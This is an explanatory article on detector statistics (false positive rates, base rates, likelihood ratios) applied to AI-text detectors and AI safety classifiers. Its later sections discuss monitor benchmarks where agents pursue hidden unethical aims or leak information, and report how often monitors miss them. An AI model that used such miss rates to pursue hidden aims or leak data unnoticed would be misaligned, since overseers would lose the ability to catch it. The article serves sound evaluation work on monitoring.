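# Measuring the Reliability of AI-Text Detectors and Safety Classifiers

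## Detectors, safety classifiers and their two kinds of error

A detector is a tool that reports whether an input has some target property. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have brought two kinds of detector into everyday use. AI-text detectors report whether a language model wrote a piece of text. Their main users include teachers and universities. Safety classifiers report whether a request to an AI system, or the system's output or behaviour, is dangerous. AI companies run them on their own products.

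AI-text detectors and safety classifiers can both make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the tool flags an input that lacks the target property, such as when a detector labels an essay "AI" that a student wrote without AI. A false negative occurs when the tool fails to flag an input that has the property.

At Adelphi University in New York State, a detector sold by the plagiarism-software company Turnitin labelled a student's essay "100 per cent" AI-generated, according to Tan and Cheong's *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*. The student denied it, and two other detectors rated the essay entirely human-written, so at least one of the three tools was wrong. The university disciplined the student, then a freshman, who sued. On 28 January 2026 a state judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to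 expunge the record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). The university had defended Turnitin's tool as reliable and said it had also considered the essay's content, but Newsday reported that the judge faulted it for failing to consider the two contrary results.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a smaller AI system, built into the chatbot product, that watches for risky biology requests to Claude Fable 5. When this classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology queries, so someone who only wanted help reading a lab result could lose access to the stronger model. Anthropic accepted these false positives because missing a single dangerous request might help someone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it retrained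 the classifier on narrower rules, and biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

### Kinds of instrument

Many AI-text detectors are classifiers trained on large numbers of texts labeled as human or AI. The research group Epoch AI puts the commercial tools Pangram and Originality.ai in this class. Other methods rely on how predictable a text is to a language model, which assigns a probability to each successive word. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text, and AI writing tends to have lower perplexity than human writing. GPTZero, another commercial tool, uses perplexity together with "burstiness", the amount by which predictability varies across the text. *AEyeDE* (2026) explains that GLTR, a research tool, scores each word or word fragment by its probability, its rank among the alternatives and the model's overall uncertainty at that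 point. Predictability is a real signal, but Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that people writing in a second language, or in a technical field with stock formulations, also produce predictable prose. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good*, notes a different weakness in trained classifiers, whose training texts go out of date as new models appear. Tewari also describes watermarks, hidden patterns that an AI vendor builds into its model's output and that anyone with the right key can check for. Watermarks work only if the vendor cooperates.

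Most safety classifiers are guard models or probes. A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts, responses or both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fine-tuned one of Anthropic's smaller models to assess a response while the main model is still producing it. The classifier also sees the user's prompt, because some harmful answers look innocent when read alone. Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of computation. A probe avoids most of that computation because it is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already computes while processing a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes. Probes and language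 models also work well together, with a probe screening all the traffic and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model. In the Google experiments, these cases were under a tenth of the total.

### From score to verdict

Nearly all of these tools compute a score that rises as the input looks more like the target, then flag the input if its score is at or above a threshold. The usual way to choose the threshold starts with inputs that certainly lack the target property. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scores 30,925 human-written abstracts and places the threshold at the 99th percentile, so the detector flags about 1% of them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly set thresholds for their guard models that led to refusals in 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

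Commercial products often come with their own rule for labeling a text. Pangram 4 returns the fractions of a text that it rates as AI-written, AI-assisted and human. *IdeaLens* (2026), following Pangram's technical report, counts a text as AI when the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. A document rated 30% AI-written and 50% AI-assisted scores 0.55, so it counts as AI. If only 35% were AI-assisted, it would score 0.475 and fall below the threshold.

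### The table of truth and verdict

Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays, and somebody knows which 100 of them a language model wrote. These numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Human-written | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

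The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the detector flags an input that has the target property. In the top row, it is 90 of 100, or 90%. Medical writers call this rate sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the detector flags an input that lacks the property. In the second row, it is 18 of 900, or 2%. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all inputs that have the property, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

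The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the probability that a flagged input has the target property. In the first column of figures, 90 of the 108 flagged essays were AI-written, so the PPV is 83%. The PPV depends on how many AI-written and human-written essays were tested, because that column includes both, whereas the TPR and the FPR each describe only one kind of essay. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, connects the three quantities.

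Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97.2% in this example. A reader can't work out the TPR, FPR, base rate or PPV from that figure alone.

On live traffic, where the truth about each input is unknown, a company can observe only the bottom row. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, a figure that includes both correct flags and false alarms. False alarms therefore cannot exceed 0.05% of the traffic, but the figure gives no information about misses.

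### Why one error trades against the other

A score threshold can separate AI-written from human-written text without error only if every AI-written text scores higher than every human-written one. In practice the scores overlap, because some people write prose that scores high and some AI text scores low, so any threshold misclassifies some texts of at least one kind. Schnell shows that no engineering can remove all of these errors. When a text could have come from either source, even an ideal detector that knew all the probabilities would sometimes be wrong. If the two sources were equally common, its error rate would be half the overlap between their probability distributions.

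Raising the threshold therefore removes false positives and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. With a stricter threshold, the detector in the table might flag 75 of the AI-written essays and 9 of the human-written ones, and with a looser threshold it might flag 98 and 90. Each threshold gives a pair of TPR and FPR, called an operating point. The three operating points here are 75% and 1%, 90% and 2%, and 98% and 10%. Moving from the second to the third is a poor tradeoff because it catches eight more AI-written essays but adds 72 false accusations.

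Real tools show the same trade-off. *SnapJudge* (2026) tests Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs. Pangram's own labels, for which its maker reports an FPR of 0.004%, caught only 32.4% of the AI-written proofs. Resetting the threshold to allow an FPR of 0.1% raised the detection rate to 65.6%.

How users interpret a label can also shift the operating point. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", and the user must decide whether that counts as a flag. In Epoch AI's tests on AI text that imitated a particular author's style, counting "Mixed" as a flag cut Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1%, with no new false positives among 495 human passages. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that on application essays that predate ChatGPT, counting GPTZero's "Mixed" verdicts as flags and also accepting its less confident verdicts raised the false positive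 rate about tenfold.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how often it can occur. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a small FPR on ordinary requests would disrupt many innocent users. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. Anthropic's biology update retrained the classifier with this aim. The company checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful requests, but it published the fall in fallbacks without a miss rate.

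The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the tool flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. The more the curve bends towards a high TPR at a low FPR, the better the scores separate positive from negative inputs. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises it as a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

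AUROC needs no threshold, which is useful for comparing tools but a drawback for anyone about to use one. It gives FPRs between 50% and 60%, where no university or AI company would operate, as much weight as FPRs between 0% and 10%. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, measured the area on a logarithmic scale, between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%. Other researchers report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, often 1%.

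### Three questions to keep apart

Testing a tool on labelled examples gives its TPR and FPR, which show how often it errs on each kind of input. Epoch AI ran such a test in June 2026, using human passages published before 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, about 4%. Each of the three tools missed at most 2 of 297 AI passages written from a plain prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% of AI passages that imitated an author's style.

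How far to believe a particular flag depends on the PPV, which the FPR alone does not determine. The two are easy to confuse, even for a vendor. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli, writing as Turnitin's chief product officer, gives a sentence-level false positive rate of around 4% and takes it to mean a 4% likelihood that a highlighted sentence is human-written. If the figure is a false positive rate in the usual sense, this inference fails, because the figure is the share of human-written sentences that the tool highlights. The share of highlighted sentences that are human-written may be far larger. In the table above, the FPR is 2%, yet 18 of the 108 flagged essays, or 17%, are human-written.

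Error rates can be very different on inputs unlike those used in testing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tests widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human-written passages. Its AUROC was 0.292, below the 0.5 expected from chance, because it tended to score human text above machine text. Even when the thresholds were reset on Kazakh text to an FPR of 1%, none of the detectors caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages. Error rates can also differ between groups of inputs in the same language and on the same service. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

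## How the base rate changes what a flag means

Bayes' theorem, which relates the PPV to the TPR, the FPR and the base rate, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9 and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

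### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Take an essay that a detector has flagged, and assume that either a person or a language model wrote it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each:

P(AI given flag) = P(flag given AI) × P(AI) / P(flag)

P(human given flag) = P(flag given human) × P(human) / P(flag)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(flag). P(flag given AI) is the TPR and P(flag given human) is the FPR, and their ratio is the likelihood ratio (LR) of the flag. What remains is

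odds after the flag = odds before the flag × LR

The detector at the invented university in the previous section had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, which gives an LR of 45. One essay in ten was AI-written, so the odds before the flag were 1/9. Multiplying these odds by the LR gives odds of 5 that a flagged essay was AI-written. That is a probability of 5/6, the same 83% that came from counting essays in the table.

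Schnell uses the example of a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 19. Suppose 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written. The detector flags 95 of the 100 AI-written essays and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are right. If half of the essays are AI-written, it produces 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. The odds that a flag is right are the odds that an essay is AI-written multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is 1/99 × 19 in the first case and 1 × 19 in the second. At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 1/19 × 19, so half of the flags are right.

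The formula also applies to essays the detector doesn't flag. For these, the LR is 5% divided by 95%, or 1/19. At a 1% base rate, an unflagged essay has about a 0.05% chance of being AI-written, so a clean result is very reassuring even though most of the detector's flags in the same class are wrong.

### The base-rate fallacy

Suppose a teacher knows that a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and concludes that a flagged essay is 95% likely to be AI-written. The teacher has confused P(flag given AI) with P(AI given flag). This is a form of the base-rate fallacy, which is ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. Turnitin's product officer made a closely related mistake in the statement quoted earlier by treating an FPR as the chance that a flag is wrong.

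P(flag given AI) and P(AI given flag) are equal only when the number of flagged essays equals the number of AI-written essays. In Schnell's example with a 1% base rate, the detector flags 5.9 times as many essays as are AI-written, so P(AI given flag) is 95% divided by 5.9, which is the 16% found above.

The mistake is easy to miss because test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative inputs. On such a set, Schnell's detector has a TPR and PPV of 95% each. Balanced sets can also hide large differences between tools. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares AIDE-ProGAN, a detector of AI-generated images, with an ensemble of several detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, AIDE-ProGAN has a PPV of 57% and the ensemble has a PPV of 13%, because the ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply LRs of about 129 and 15. With equal numbers of real and synthetic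 images, the same LRs would give PPVs of 99% and 94%.

### How strong a flag has to be

Turning the formula round gives the LR that a flag needs in order to reach a wanted PPV:

LR needed = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − base rate) / base rate]

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves a lower limit on the likelihood ratio that any yes-or-no classifier needs for its flags to be right a given share of the time. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time.

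| Base rate | LR needed for a PPV of 50% | LR needed for a PPV of 90% | Highest FPR that allows a PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 891 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 8,991 | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 89,991 | 0.0011% |

The last column assumes a perfect TPR. Because the TPR cannot exceed 100%, the LR cannot exceed 1 divided by the FPR. When the target is rare, a higher TPR therefore raises the PPV only slightly. If Schnell's detector caught every AI-written essay, its PPV at a 1% base rate would rise from 16.1% to 16.8%. Cutting its FPR from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise the PPV to 66%.

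The bottom rows matter for safety classifiers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates how often real chatbot conversations have the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their picture of reality. Its estimate for each severe form is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". A classifier with an LR of 100, far better than Schnell's detector, would have a PPV of about 1% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and about 9% at 1 in 1,000.

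Pollanen writes about tools that score criminal defendants before trial and flag some as "high risk" for re-arrest for a violent felony. In most US jurisdictions, 2–5% of defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony. At 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts current tools at between 2 and 6. Many published evaluations test the tools on any re-arrest, which happens to 20–30% of defendants. At those rates, a flag needs an LR of only 4 or less to be right half the time, so a tool can look useful in the evaluation and still be wrong about most of the people it flags for violence.

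Rescaling a tool's scores doesn't get round this limit. Pollanen proves that if the new scores keep everyone in the same order, the same people are above the corresponding threshold and the LR is unchanged. Moving the threshold can change the LR. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe meant to catch the point at which an AI agent gives in and leaks information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%, and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused. Only 24% of its flags were real leaks, as expected from an LR of 15 when leaks are about 2% of calls. A much stricter threshold caught only 21% of the leaks but flagged 0.1% of the calls in refusing episodes, for an LR of around 200. At the same base rate, about four in five of its flags would be right.

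The base rate and the error rates must also be measured over the same unit, such as calls or episodes. With the looser threshold, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, although the nominal rate was 5% of calls. That may be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if each flag halts the agent, more than half of the episodes stop.

### Monitors at a realistic base rate

Researchers who test safety classifiers have begun to account for the base rate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) test monitors on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. Because misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it, they avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and so changes with the base rate. They instead report the true positive rate at a false positive rate below 10%. But 10% is a very loose limit when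 the target is rare. A monitor with a 10% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, and if one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, about 99% of its flags would be false.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) restates each monitor's results as precision at a chosen base rate. The benchmark contains pairs of action sequences for the same task, one ethical and one with a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before anything openly unethical happens. In one sequence, a university revises its admissions criteria and discusses how well applicants fit with its faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they make it easier to choose candidates tied to particular professors.

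*PreAct-Bench* takes the restatement's 8% base rate from studies of real chatbot use, in which roughly that share of user queries were malicious. Its worked example has 100 queries, 8 of them malicious, and a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The detector flags about 7 malicious queries and 9 harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are right.

The table gives results for five of the monitors, all of them language models. The last column extends the calculation to a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

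| Monitor | Unethical sequences missed | PPV at 8% | PPV at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | not determined |

*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical sequences and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate. No monitor in its main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed the fewest unethical sequences, but about two in three of its flags would be false at that base rate. On the academic tasks alone, GPT-5.4 met both conditions, missing 22% of unethical sequences and raising no false alarms.

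GPT-5.4's precision was perfect because it raised no false alarms in the test, but its true FPR could still be above zero. Even zero false alarms in 1,000 trials would be compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With that FPR and GPT-5.4's miss rate, the PPV would be about 95% at a base rate of 8%, but only about 19% at 1 in 1,000. Showing that a monitor is reliable for very rare behaviour takes far more harmless test cases than this benchmark provides.

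The 8% figure is also weakly supported. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that the share of malicious user queries is not the rate at which models misbehave, and uses it only as the closest available proxy. People often ask chatbots for harmful things, but an agent given an ordinary task may pursue a hidden aim much less often. If so, the last column is more realistic than the one beside it.

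### When a flag justifies action

A low PPV does not by itself make a detector useless. Whether to act on a flag depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the flag is right. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

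If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, acting on a flag is worthwhile only when the PPV is above 50%. A detector with an LR of 19 has a PPV of about 1.9% when the base rate is 1 in 1,000, so acting on its flags is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic could defend a biology classifier that blocked so many innocent questions on these grounds. A university that disciplines students needs a PPV above 50%, because a false accusation does more harm than one undetected essay.

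The threshold can sometimes come from an experiment. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a tag in the text marks a language model's last reasoning step as possibly wrong. This warning can lead the model to correct a faulty derivation, but it can also disrupt a sound one. When Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to rethink, false warnings disrupted 22.8% of its sound derivations, so at least 58.9% of a monitor's flags would have to be right to help that model. In the most favourable case, more than 70% of the flags could be wrong and the warnings would still raise overall accuracy.

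### A good detector of the wrong thing

Jessica Hullman's *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* applies the cost rule to a conference that screens papers with Pangram. Her model has three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors leave much of the thinking and writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. The conference wants to reject papers by type B authors and accept the others.

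Pangram is nearly perfect in this model. It flags almost every paper by types B and C, and about 1 in 10,000 papers by type A. The false flags on type A are few enough to ignore, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is close to

share of type B / (share of type B + share of type C)

Hullman supposes that 40% of authors are type A, 40% type B and 20% type C. The probability that a flagged paper is unacceptable is then 40/60, or two thirds. She also supposes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one, so the rejection threshold is 2/(2 + 1), also two thirds. If type C grows to 25% at the expense of type A, the probability falls to 62% and the conference should not reject on the flag alone. The same is true if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, because the threshold then rises to 75%.

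The flag has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 as evidence that AI wrote the text, but only 3 as evidence that the author is type B, because a third of the other authors are type C and Pangram flags them too. The second ratio would stay at 3 even if the detector never flagged a human-written paper. To identify type B authors, the conference would need evidence about who did the thinking.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference whose screening prompted the model, avoided part of this problem through its rules. Its position-paper track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes (NeurIPS, 2026), so a type C paper also broke the rules. Under that policy, what Pangram tries to detect is close to what the conference prohibited, and nearly every flag would be correct on Hullman's figures. The chairs acknowledged that they often could not tell responsible heavy users of AI from irresponsible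 ones, and decided that authors should bear the burden of proof. They rejected 178 submissions and asked for evidence of how another 123 were written.

Their thresholds also fit the odds formula. They rejected a paper outright if its Pangram score was at least 0.9. A score of 0.5 was enough if its authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing, and 0.8 was enough if, for instance, an author already had another rejected submission. Evidence from outside the text raises the odds before the flag, so a weaker flag can be enough. But an earlier rejection is weaker evidence if it also rested on Pangram, because an author whose natural style misleads the tool could then count as suspicious twice.

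Hullman warns readers not to trust her numbers, since nobody knows how many authors of each type there are. She also leaves out authors who take their ideas from AI and write the text themselves, and she doesn't account for how screening affects the way people choose to write. Even without exact shares, the flag is weak evidence of type B whenever type C makes up a large part of the other authors.

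### When nobody knows the base rate

A university can't avoid guessing the base rate by relying only on a detector's measured error rates, because working out how likely a flag is to be correct requires a base rate. Anyone who treats a flag from Schnell's detector as 95% certain has assumed that half of all essays are AI-written, which is a poor guess for many classes.

A rough range for the base rate is often enough to interpret a flag. NeurIPS ran Pangram on four sets of its own submissions, and the share with the maximum AI score ranged from 0.4% in one track in 2025 to 28.2% in the position-paper track in 2026. These are shares of papers flagged, and estimating the true base rates would require correcting for the detector's errors, but they give a plausible range for the conference. If Pangram catches nearly all AI text and its FPR is 1 in 10,000, the PPV is about 98% at the bottom of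 the range and above 99.9% at the top, so the uncertainty hardly matters. With an FPR of 0.1%, the PPV runs from 80% to 99.7%, and a careful chair would want to know more about papers in the track with the 0.4% share. With Schnell's detector, the PPV runs from 7% to 88%, so a flag means little without a narrower range for the base rate.

Another approach is to calculate how high the base rate would have to be for a flag to justify action. Suppose a university will discipline a student only if it is 99% sure the essay is AI-written. With an LR of 19, about 84% of essays would have to be AI-written before a flag alone would be enough. A dean who doesn't know whether the true figure is 5% or 50% can still conclude that the flag is insufficient. For the severe conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, most flags from a classifier with an LR of 100 would be wrong across the whole estimated range, so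 an operator can plan for human review without knowing where in that range the true rate lies.

The objection is stronger when it concerns a particular person. A student's essay belongs to a class, a university and a subject, each with its own base rate, and the student may also have drafts or a record of similar work. The odds before the flag should reflect all of this, as well as how the essay came to be tested. A teacher who checks only suspicious essays faces a higher base rate than one who checks them all, provided that the suspicion rests on something the detector doesn't already measure. If the teacher was suspicious because the prose was smooth and predictable, and the detector also responds to predictability, multiplying the raised odds by the full likelihood ratio counts the same evidence twice.

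## How strongly one verdict supports its conclusion

A conclusion can be very probable after a flag even though the flag adds little support for it. If 99% of the articles on a website are AI-written, an article that a detector flags is almost certainly AI-written, but that was almost certain before the flag. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, a flag from Schnell's hypothetical detector raises the probability that an essay is AI-written to only 16%, but that is a sixteenfold increase. A teacher with other evidence about a student needs to know how much the flag adds to that evidence.

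Philosophers of science call these two ideas absolute and incremental confirmation, and *Bayesian Confirmation* (Brössel and Huber, 2015) defines both. Let H be the hypothesis that a language model wrote an essay, and let E be the detector's verdict. E absolutely confirms H if P(H given E) is above a fixed level of at least one half. E incrementally confirms H if P(H given E) is higher than P(H), the probability without the verdict. For a flag, P(H given E) is the PPV and P(H) is the base rate, so the flag that raises the probability to 16% confirms H incrementally but not absolutely.

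### Five measures of support

A flag incrementally confirms H whenever the TPR is higher than the FPR, but there is much less agreement on how to measure the amount of confirmation. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) lists eight measures and gives four cases that no two measures rank in the same order. The table shows the measures that matter most for detectors and who proposed them.

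| Measure | Formula | For a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (Carnap, 1950) | P(H given E) − P(H) | PPV − base rate |
| Ratio (Keynes, 1921) | P(H given E) / P(H) | PPV / base rate |
| Log likelihood ratio (Good, 1950) | log [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)] | log (TPR / FPR) |
| Nozick's measure (1981) | P(E given H) − P(E given not-H) | TPR − FPR |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure (1952) | [P(E given H) − P(E given not-H)] / [P(E given H) + P(E given not-H)] | (TPR − FPR) / (TPR + FPR) |

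The difference and the ratio depend on the base rate, while the other three depend only on the TPR and the FPR. Those rates may also vary from one use to another (discussed in a later section).

Dividing the top and bottom of Kemeny and Oppenheim's formula by the FPR gives (LR − 1) / (LR + 1). This quantity rises with the LR, so it puts cases in the same order, as does the logarithm of the LR. It also has a convenient scale, from −1 for a verdict that refutes H, through 0 for an uninformative one, to 1 for one that proves H.

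### Two detectors compared

Detector A has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, like Schnell's. Detector B flags text less often, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%. Which detector's flag is stronger evidence?

Nozick's measure ranks A above B, with scores of 0.90 and 0.60. The LR ranks B higher, at 600 against 19 for A, and so does Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, at 0.997 against 0.900. The rankings differ because the measures treat small false positive rates differently. Cutting an FPR from 5% to 0.1% adds only 0.049 to Nozick's measure but multiplies the LR by 50. Among Schnell's 10,000 essays, with a 1% base rate, A flags 95 correctly and 495 falsely, while B flags 60 correctly and about 10 falsely, so a flag from B is more likely to be correct.

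The difference and the ratio also favour B when both detectors examine the same class, but their values change greatly with the base rate.

| Base rate | A: PPV | A: difference | A: ratio | B: PPV | B: difference | B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.1% | 0.15 | 16.1 | 85.8% | 0.85 | 85.8 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.45 | 1.9 | 99.8% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 99.998% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

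A's difference measure is small at a base rate of 1% because the flag still leaves H improbable, and small at 99% because H was already almost certain. It peaks at about 0.63, when the base rate is 19%. Because the measure varies with the base rate even for the same flag from the same tool, a vendor could not publish a single value that applies everywhere.

Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, argues that designers of software that detects computer break-ins should report an alarm's likelihood ratio (LR) and leave the user to estimate the odds before the alarm. Szolovits was objecting to an alarm report, shown by a presenter, with the line "Certainty: 60", which meant that the designer expected 60% of such alarms to be real attacks. A designer can't know this without knowing where the customer will install the software.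 An alarm with an LR of 100 could mean about a 1% chance of a break-in on a student's home computer, but about a 98% chance on a staff computer at a university that hackers have just threatened.

### Youden's J

For a flag, Nozick's measure equals Youden's J, an index that the statistician W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950. J is sensitivity (the TPR) plus specificity (1 − FPR) minus 1, which simplifies to TPR − FPR. A perfect test has a J of 1, and a test that flags both kinds of input equally often has a J of 0.

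The cutoff with the highest J can be the one where a positive result is the weakest evidence. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) compares three cutoffs for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. At the lowest cutoff, the test catches 83.4% of cancers but also flags 61.1% of healthy men, for a J of 0.22. At the usual cutoff, it catches 20.5% and flags 6.2%, for a J of 0.14. If a doctor initially puts a patient's chance of cancer at 50%, a positive result raises it to only 58% at the lowest cutoff, compared with 77% at the usual one.

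Researchers often use J to choose a threshold, by taking whichever score makes it largest. Youden wrote that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only at a base rate of 50%. J subtracts the share of positives missed and the share of negatives flagged, so when positives are rare, each miss is a larger share of its group and costs more. One miss counts as much as

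(1 − base rate) / base rate

false positives. That is 3 at a base rate of 25%. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, choosing the threshold by J would mean treating one undetected essay as being as bad as 99 false accusations.

Smits objects only to using J by default, when nobody has decided that the harms of a miss and a false positive stand in the ratio it implies. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, J's heavy penalty for misses may be sensible.

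### When the detector does not flag

Deeks and Altman (2004) note that each test result has its own likelihood ratio. For an essay that the detector doesn't flag, it is

LR of a negative verdict = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

An LR below 1 is evidence against H, and the closer it is to 0, the stronger the evidence. A negative verdict from A has an LR of 1/19, the same as for Schnell's detector. A negative verdict from B has an LR of 0.40/0.999, or about 1/2.5, so it is much weaker evidence than A's, although B's flag was stronger evidence than A's. In a class where half the essays are AI-written, an essay that A passes has a 5% chance of being AI-written, compared with 29% for an essay that B passes.

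| | A flags | B flags | A does not flag | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 19 | 600 | 1/19 | 1/2.5 |
| Log LR (base 10) | 1.28 | 2.78 | −1.28 | −0.40 |
| Nozick's measure | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure | 0.90 | 0.997 | −0.90 | −0.43 |

*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a paper on tuberculosis tests, inverts the negative LR because fractions below 1 are awkward to compare. It calls the LR of a positive result the test's "confirming power" and the inverted LR of a negative result its "excluding power". For either power, values from 2 to 5 bring small changes in probability, values from 5 to 10 moderate changes, and values above 10 large ones. Detector A has a confirming power and an excluding power of 19 each. Detector B has a confirming power of 600 but an excluding power of only 2.5, so it is excellent for ruling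 AI writing in and poor for ruling it out. Lowering B's FPR further would not help it rule AI writing out, because the negative LR can't fall below 1 − TPR, which is 0.40 for B.

Silveira and colleagues compare two medical tests that both have a J of 0.78. The first has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 80%, and the second has these figures swapped. If a patient has a 50% chance of disease before testing, a positive result raises that chance to 83% with the first test and 98% with the second. A negative result lowers it to 2.4% with the first and 17% with the second.

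J doesn't show this because Nozick's measure gives a flag and a negative verdict scores of equal size and opposite sign. Crupi and colleagues repeat an argument by the philosophers Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson against any measure that does this. Learning that a card drawn from an ordinary deck is a jack raises the probability that it is a face card from 23% to 100%, while learning that it isn't a jack lowers that probability only to 17%. Nozick's measure still gives these two pieces of evidence equal and opposite strengths of 1/3 and −1/3.

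A user who has a separate LR for each verdict can also combine detectors that disagree, as the ones in the Adelphi case did. If A flags an essay and B doesn't, the combined LR is 19 × 0.40, or 7.6, which would raise a 10% probability to 46%. If B flags it and A doesn't, the combined LR is about 32, and the probability rises to 78%. Multiplying the LRs requires the two verdicts to be independent among essays of the same kind, and they are not if both detectors respond to predictable prose.

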